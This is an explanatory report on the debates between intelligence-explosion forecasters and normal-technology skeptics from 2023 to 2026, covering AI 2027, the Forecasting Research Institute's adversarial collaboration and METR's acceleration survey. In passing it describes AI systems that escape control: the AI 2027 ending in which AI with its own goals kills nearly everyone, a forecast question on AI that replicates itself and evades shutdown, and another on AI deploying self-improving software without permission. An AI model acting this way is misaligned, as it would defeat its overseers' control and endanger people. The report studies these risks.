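# Structured exchanges between intelligence explosion proponents and normal-technology skeptics, 2023 to 2026

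## The two camps and what they disagree about

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, compounding rise in AI capability that begins once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. By the mid-2020s, some forecasters expected this process to start within a few years. Others expected AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and a few expected enormous economic effects without an intelligence explosion. From 2023 to 2026, people from these camps met in forecasting studies, recorded debates, a closed workshop and a jointly signed essay, and answered one another on blogs.

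Two texts published twelve days apart in April 2025 became the usual reference points. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and set out a dated scenario of how that might happen. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who came from AI safety and policy; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them readable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They hold that AI is a general-purpose technology whose transformative effects will take decades, and that people can stay in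 control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

### How an explosion would work

The intelligence explosion argument starts with AI systems taking over AI research, beginning with coding, which speeds up the research. Each improvement produces a better AI researcher, which finds the next improvement sooner. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. In the argument's last step, the resulting systems act on the world outside the laboratory.

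*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through these steps. Lifland retold the plot in an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By early 2026, AI makes software progress 50% faster. In 2027 it automates coding and then the rest of AI research, and within about a year of automating coding it far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task. In 2028 robots are building more robots. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China race, and AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer method and ends up with systems that do what people want, though Lifland conceded that this ending needs some luck.

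Most of the reasoning about speed is in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027 and asked how long the remaining milestones would take if the computing power used for training did not increase.

| Milestone | Speed of software research compared with humans alone | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
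|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: equals the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: equals the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
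| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

The calculation divides the time humans alone would need by the speed of research. Nineteen years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. Because the speed rises from 25 to 250 times normal over the period, the median dates are four months apart. By the same calculation, more than a century of human research would take about a year.

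These multipliers already allow for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold but research as a whole only fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose which ones to try. They had nothing to measure, so they based the multipliers on their own reasoning and on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Their stated uncertainty is therefore huge. The 80 percent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and the range for the last stretch of human-only work runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

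An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of hardware is also called a software-only singularity. Kokotajlo and Lifland focused on it because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

The title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion about when its authors expected strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because of a long tail of slower possibilities. At publication, the medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen, according to a footnote in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that both teams signed in November 2025.

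### The normal-technology reply

Narayanan and Kapoor start instead with the people who would have to use the technology. They divide its path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, which often requires them to reorganize. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting law firms to take up the tool in large numbers.

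The stages run at different speeds, and on this view the later ones determine how fast society changes. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compared AI with the electrification of factories, which required new forms of organization as well as electric motors. He also contrasted the 40 percent of American adults who used generative AI with estimates that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that deployment is not diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to them on any given day.

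So far this leaves room for an explosion inside a laboratory while the rest of the world lags behind. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that slow adoption holds back innovation in AI capabilities. According to Narayanan's slides, AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. The newsletter Second Thoughts drew the same contrast between the two texts in *Lab vs. Life*. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a research lab, while for Narayanan and Kapoor progress depends on feedback between research and real use.

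Recursive self-improvement therefore matters much less to them than to their opponents, because the obstacles they have in mind lie outside the AI system, and a system cannot remove those by improving its own design. But in a passage that the joint essay reprints, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

### Skeptics of different kinds

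"Skeptic" is a loose word for this camp, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept it. They wrote that a view comparing AI to electricity counts as skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. Here it means someone who doubts the intelligence explosion but may still expect a great deal from AI.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are the clearest example. They worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower did soar, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed along with it. Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. Both still forecast explosive economic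 growth, but they expected it to come from automation across the whole economy rather than a burst of research in one industry. They are closer to Kokotajlo than to Narayanan on how large the eventual change will be.

Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, tend to be skeptical for different reasons. They made up nine of the eleven skeptics in a 2023 study summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. These skeptics relied on base rates, or how often comparable things have happened before. They thought a rapid catastrophe unlikely because the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. A forecaster can hold this position without a theory of how technology spreads, and may have no view on whether algorithms or chips hold back AI research.

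### Four questions that people run together

"Will there be an intelligence explosion?" is too broad a question to distinguish these positions because it combines at least four questions: when AI will automate AI research, whether progress will then accelerate, how fast the wider world will change, and how dangerous that will be.

The timing question depends on what counts as automation. AI R&D automation covers any use of AI that speeds up the research and engineering behind better AI, from a programmer's assistant to a laboratory with no human researchers. Two people can therefore agree that automation is under way but disagree by decades about when it will be complete. *AI 2027* places full automation of the research process before the end of 2027. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

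The dispute over whether progress then accelerates is largely about computing power, because artificial researchers need chips to test their ideas. Patel put to his guests the optimistic case that better software lets each AI run on less computing power, so the same chips can support more researchers and more experiments. Besiroglu answered that even if research effort is all that matters, past returns to it could imply either exponential or faster-than-exponential improvement. He added that progress in algorithms has tended to keep pace with growth in hardware, which suggests that algorithmic progress depends on hardware. Patel was unconvinced, since OpenAI had once overtaken Google DeepMind with less computing power. The evidence cannot settle this, because firms seldom increase research effort enormously without also increasing their hardware.

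The answers to these two questions are also linked. Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI arrived in 2027, and Besiroglu, who doubts the idea, replied "quite high". An arrival that early would leave little time to build more hardware, so software would have to account for most of the progress. The disagreement about the mechanism may therefore come partly from disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

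Change in the wider world could be slow even after a fast intelligence explosion, if diffusion works as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Erdil and Besiroglu expect fast change without any explosion. How dangerous AI would be is a separate question. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. They argue that greater capability will not remove the barriers to diffusion, and that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of giving those systems the right goals. In the 2023 study, skeptics and worried experts gave nearly the same probability, 90 and 88 percent, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, but their estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by then differed more than a hundredfold.

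### How to judge an exchange

In academic psychology, the standard for this sort of meeting is the adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design or carry out together to find what divides them. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, began promoting the practice in 2001. He wanted it to replace the usual round of critique, reply and rejoinder, according to the introduction to his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania asks each side to describe the other's position in terms the other accepts, and then asks both to design methods they consider fair. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), which draws on a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, found that personal conflict was generally minor but that the projects needed more effort at the start than ordinary joint research.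 Most of the exchanges about an intelligence explosion were closer to podcast debates, which require much less of their participants, than to adversarial collaborations.

In each case, the useful questions are whether anyone's probabilities changed, whether the participants named a crux, whether they agreed on a test, and whether a prediction they shared came true.

Changes in forecasts are easy to see but hard to interpret, because people also revise their forecasts when the news changes. In the 2023 study, many participants did not credit their revisions to the arguments they had heard. Criticism can also work slowly and outside any organized exchange. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revision by the organization behind *AI 2027*, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Lifland told Filan that two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger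 who writes as titotal, had found real faults in the original timelines model. By the time of that interview, he was already inclined to bring his dates forward again, this time because of new AI releases and revenue figures. Changes in Narayanan and Kapoor's views are harder to track because their essay describes what they take to be the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute expresses this numerically. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent, and some event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If the event would raise the skeptic's estimate to 3.37 percent and its absence would lower it to 0.41 percent, the question is informative, even though the two answers average out to the original 1 percent. If the estimate would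 stay at 1 percent either way, the question is not a crux for that person. A question can also be a crux for only one side. Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Scott Alexander, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not one for them.

Agreement on a test goes further, because both sides must accept in advance what would count against them. A prediction that both camps share cannot show which camp is right if it comes true, though its failure would be awkward for both. In the joint essay of November 2025, for instance, all the authors expected that early 2029 would probably still look much like the present.

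## The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration of 2023

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. In their final forecasts, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views. Yet the two groups often agreed about AI in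 the near term. Their forecasts of when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2030 for experts and 2035 for superforecasters, were closer than their forecasts of extinction.

Readers of the results suggested reasons why the discussion had failed. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that team discussion declined over the months.

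The institute designed a smaller, more intensive study to meet these objections and ran it in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration. The study was about catastrophe, and participants were not asked to forecast whether AI progress would become explosive or how much AI would speed up AI research. It is relevant to the intelligence explosion because of a few questions about the pace of AI progress and what it revealed about how the two kinds of forecaster reason.

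### Who took part and what they did

The institute picked eleven skeptics from the tournament. Each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. The eleven "concerned" participants came mostly from outside the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended candidates, and the institute then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists at organizations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. It expected all eleven to put the risk above 10 percent, but two put it at 9 and 4 percent.

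The organizers chose people for their opposed views, so the size of the initial gap is not evidence of how opinion divides among experts at large. The study could test whether the gap would shrink and examine the reasons for the disagreement.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

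Most of the debate took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads and stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one member of the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes together. Participants and staff produced about 250 candidate cruxes this way. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for "flash" forecasts of about ten minutes each. It set aside about an hour for each of four other questions, some of which were refined versions of flash questions.

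The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, partly because the skeptics were given more preparation. They read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, which argues for taking advanced AI very seriously, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned group had no comparable preparation in the skeptics' arguments, so the design, if anything, gave the case for worry a better chance to persuade.

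### How far the forecasts moved

Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, but the skeptics' average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

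Persuasion may explain little of the five-point fall in the concerned participants' forecasts. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to react to it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave that reaction as their reason, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news but skipped the discussions, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the discussions caused.

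A few changes came from the exercise. One concerned participant went from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive for a while. One skeptic said on a call that they had perhaps an even chance of changing their forecast within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized this meant their forecast was already too low and raised it tenfold, to one in ten million.

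Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they had not, and 41 percent that it was complicated. Those scholars often had new experimental results to argue over, whereas the 2023 participants had mainly each other's arguments, many of which they already knew.

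The strict definition of catastrophe does not explain the gap either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the skeptics.

### What they expected in the longer run

Both groups expected AI to surpass people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, but they disagreed about when it would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. This difference in timing explains much of why the skeptics' figures were low. When the institute asked for a date, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

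Skeptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that AI would take longer to acquire physical abilities than cognitive ones. The median skeptic also saw a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned participant. The skeptics' views, which came mostly from forecasters with no published theory of technology to defend, are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about diffusion two years later.

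The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute extended the period to a thousand years and asked about a wider range of outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
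| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over a longer horizon. But the agreement is weak. The totals are similar because the concerned group expects trouble this century and the skeptics spread it over the next ten centuries. The skeptics' three medians also add up to about 40 percent, while their answer in the last row implies 30 percent. Medians need not add up, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these numbers.

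### Measuring the value of a crux

To find out what would change people's minds, the institute scored candidate cruxes by their value of information. Value of information measures how much a person expects to learn about the central question from the answer to a crux.

A simple average of the possible changes will not do, because once weighted by their probabilities they cancel out. The institute therefore counted the size of each change by its effect on a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever then happened. Logarithms also make a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent count for more than one from 15 to 18 percent would suggest, which matters when half the participants are near zero. The formula is:

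Value = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D is the improvement in log score a forecaster can expect from saying p instead of q, if p is the right probability.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent and thinks a certain event is 15 percent likely, but would still put the risk at 3 percent if it happened. Then the forecaster's estimate of the risk if the event doesn't happen must also be 3 percent. Both D terms are zero, and so is the value, however dramatic the event would be.

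Now suppose the same forecaster's estimate of the risk would rise to 10 percent if the event happens. The estimate if it does not happen must then be 1.76 percent, since 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1.76 is about 3. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0230 if the event happens and 0.00133 if it does not, so the value is 0.15 × 0.0230 + 0.85 × 0.00133, or about 0.0046.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum value a question could have, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. For someone at 3 percent, the maximum is 0.0585, so this crux is worth about 8 percent of it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who initially gives the catastrophe a 20 percent chance, thinks an event is 35 percent likely, and would move to 28 percent if it happened. Her crux has almost the same value, 0.0045, but that is only 2 percent of her maximum because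 she has more uncertainty to resolve. Comparing values with the maximum matters a great deal in this study because the maximum for the median concerned participant was about seventy times that for the median skeptic.

### The strongest cruxes

The candidate questions scored low on this measure. Even when the institute took each participant's own best question, the median value was 5.3 percent of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5 percent among the skeptics. The best questions due by 2030 had even lower values for each group as a whole.

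| Event by 2030 | Median share of maximum value, concerned | Median share of maximum value, skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimates have halved | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
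| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters think it over 90% likely that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere deference, since a superforecaster who hears in 2030 that other superforecasters have become alarmed can reasonably infer that something alarming has happened. But the inference was much stronger within groups than between them. One skeptic said the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

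Only the question about replication and shutdown was very informative to both groups. It named ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The concerned group's median probability of a finding that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown was 25 percent, and the skeptics' was 1 percent. Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

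A second measure, value of discrimination, estimates how much learning the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The institute calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The METR question, in its flash or longer version, was the best crux for 49 pairs. For the median pair, learning its answer would reduce the disagreement by about 5 percent, or roughly one percentage point.

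That pair consisted of a skeptic, alias Blake, at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant, alias Yael, at 22.9 percent. Yael would move up to 30.5 percent after a yes and down to 19.4 percent after a no, while Blake would barely move either way. The gap between them would therefore widen after a yes and narrow after a no. Yael put the probability of a yes at 31.5 percent, and at those odds the expected gap in percentage points would not change. It shrinks in the institute's calculation because the institute blended Yael's odds with Blake's lower ones. The crux would therefore reduce disagreement mainly if 2030 passes without such a finding, which would leave worried people a little less worried.

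Concerned participants disagreed about whether a yes to the question should make them more or less worried, since it would suggest both that dangerous AI had come early and that evaluators were good at catching it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong objected that the question's criteria vary enormously in difficulty. On one reading, a model built for specialized hardware would have to do the work of a team of human engineers.

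Answering some questions would increase the disagreement between the groups. The answer to the one about alignment researchers would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10 percent, because concerned participants would change their views in response and most skeptics would not.

### The questions about the speed of AI progress

A few questions are closely related to the dispute over an intelligence explosion. The answers below are all ten-minute forecasts, except the one on world growth.

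| Event by 2030, unless noted | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a single month, the computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| An AI, unasked, writes software that is better at writing AI software and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
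| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% |

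Compared with the concerned group, the skeptics thought it slightly more likely that AI would write long programs reliably, and twice as likely that it would produce a famous mathematical proof. But they doubted that there would be a sudden jump. The concerned group thought the 100-fold fall in a month was seven or eight times as likely as the skeptics did. That was the closest event in the study to a software-only singularity, and both groups tended to read it as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself.

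Yet the skeptics' view of the danger depended little on speed. If that collapse in computing needs did happen, the median skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.3 percent, triple the starting figure. Even if these forecasters had accepted an intelligence explosion, they would not have expected a catastrophe. Consistent with this, neither the efficiency question nor the one about AI writing AI would close even 2 percent of the median pair's disagreement.

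Some pairs disagreed mainly about such events, although the medians don't show this. A participant in the concerned group with the alias Pascal thought it 75 percent likely that an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software by 2030. Ash, a skeptic, said 10 percent. Learning whether this happened would close about a fifth of their disagreement.

The groups were furthest apart on economic growth. The lowest forecast of explosive growth by 2070 was 15 percent in the concerned group, and the highest among the skeptics was 11.2 percent. For the concerned group, this was the most informative question, about 9 percent as informative as a question could be. But it would be a poor way to settle the argument about risk, because ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI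 able to produce such growth must be dangerously powerful, and others that people must have learned to control it.

Participants also discussed self-improvement. Those who were concerned argued that human-level AI would soon speed up further progress because it could work faster and more cheaply than human researchers. Skeptics answered that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs as well as scale, that large projects usually take longer than their planners expect, and that adoption would lag. One skeptic, under the alias Kim, listed self-improvement among the concerned side's best arguments. The institute had no question that would have distinguished between these claims, such as how fast AI research would go once AI did most of it.

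### Why the groups kept disagreeing

Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the disagreement, beginning with their critics' suggestion that the two sides had never understood each other. They found little support for it. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be hard. Skeptics knew that concerned participants thought alignment was difficult and that competition would make developers careless.

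A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that survival would also require many things to go right. This argument reverses the skeptics' favorite one. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps toward disaster gives a small probability of disaster, but multiplying those of the steps toward safety gives a small probability of survival, so the answer depends on which outcome one treats as the default. In fairness to the skeptics, the report quotes only one concerned participant who gave this argument in the survey, though others made it on the forum and in calls.

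The report describes the evidence against misunderstanding as "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because the organizers judged for themselves how well the lists matched and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them. That falls short of the usual standard for adversarial collaboration, which requires each side to accept the other's description of its view.

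The groups' disagreement about 2100 may have followed from different expectations about the next few years. The crux scores are evidence against this, since no single question explained more than about a tenth of the gap. But the institute asked about one event at a time, and such events would probably happen together. Nobody forecast what they would believe if, for example, an evaluator found self-replicating models and AI was also writing better AI. Arithmetic also limits the scores. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of raising it above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of holding a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 percent.

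People may also not know how they would react. One question described two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median forecast of the risk after these disasters was 37 percent when they had ten minutes to answer, but 17 percent when they had an hour, which was lower than the group's starting forecast. They also expected particular AI policies to change their forecasts very little, but several of them later lowered their forecasts because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

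According to the report, the remaining disagreement was a difference in worldview. The skeptics relied on base rates and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants did not share that distrust, and they thought base rates were a poor guide to something unprecedented. They started from what happened to other species after humans arrived.

Commenters on the forum questioned whether this counts as a worldview. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts many-step arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only on AI, that could be special pleading. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, since people who predict a break with history have to argue from theory, while those who predict continuity can cite the historical record. Someone agreed but replied that this does not help the concerned side, because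 a complicated argument's failure to persuade capable forecasters is evidence against it.

Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who had earned that title on short-run questions, where past rates are a good guide. The concerned group was recruited largely through one foundation's contacts and the effective altruism community around it. The groups therefore differed in profession, social circle and style of reasoning, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to run a better test by finding out whether the same people would divide the same way over a different topic.

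*Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025). The subtitle changed from "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration" in the 2024 report to "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration" in the journal.

### The first results from the tournament

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 2022 forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

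| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result came five years earlier than the experts had forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had. These errors are evidence against assuming that AI capabilities will change slowly.

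However, the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have been wrong on all four. The experts may also have done better partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Superforecasters had predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts had predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a rule that assumed no change.

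The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views of long-run risk were all close to zero. The scores so far are therefore almost no help in deciding whether to believe 3 percent or 0.38 percent.

The scores are even weaker evidence in the dispute about an intelligence explosion. They cover test results, which can rise quickly whether or not AI takes over AI research or firms reorganize around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all the numbers in the table and still maintain that adoption sets the pace of social change. The scores also can't be used to compare the two sides of the 2023 collaboration, because the skeptics had taken part in the tournament but most of their opponents were recruited elsewhere.

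In later studies, the institute asked larger panels more direct questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers one round, which returned to the chance of an AI catastrophe. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030, as do nearly all the collaboration's cruxes. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

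## Conditional forecasts of AI research acceleration and its economic effects

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey on how fast AI research would go once AI did most of it, a question missing from the 2023 study. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR recruited 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters and asked them mainly for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities estimated by assuming that some other event has happened. A person who doubts that AI will soon match human researchers can still say what would follow if it did.

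### A threefold acceleration

METR defined rapid acceleration in terms of effective compute, which combines the computing power used to build a model with the quality of its algorithms. The increase from an old model to a new one is how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the new model with the old model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the new model uses twice the computing power and its better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given performance, effective compute rises fourfold.

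The participants estimated the probability that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is more demanding than "three times faster" may suggest, because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

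Without assuming any particular AI capabilities, the median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and that post-training, the later stage of training that produces reasoning models, was the most likely to speed up. The acceleration they had in mind was therefore mostly in software, though much weaker than that in *AI 2027*, where a century of research takes about a year.

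The groups' forecasts moved closer together when METR asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent. METR concluded that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But that seems true only if AI succeeds. Assuming success hardly changed the experts' median, so failure should hardly change it either, while the superforecasters' median would presumably fall below 8 percent. The gap would then be at least as wide as before.

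Neither group thought it would learn much from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day, because many participants already expected AI to surpass human scores on it by 2027. One participant wrote that the benchmark captures little of the novelty and open-ended planning that seem important for speeding up research. The groups disagreed again under a more radical assumption, that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Their skepticism is consistent with the assumption if research depends more on chips for experiments than on the number of researchers.

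The groups disagreed most about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, which involved global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecasts were above 18 percent for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. Both groups' forecasts rose by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the superforecasters' had started so low that they stayed small.

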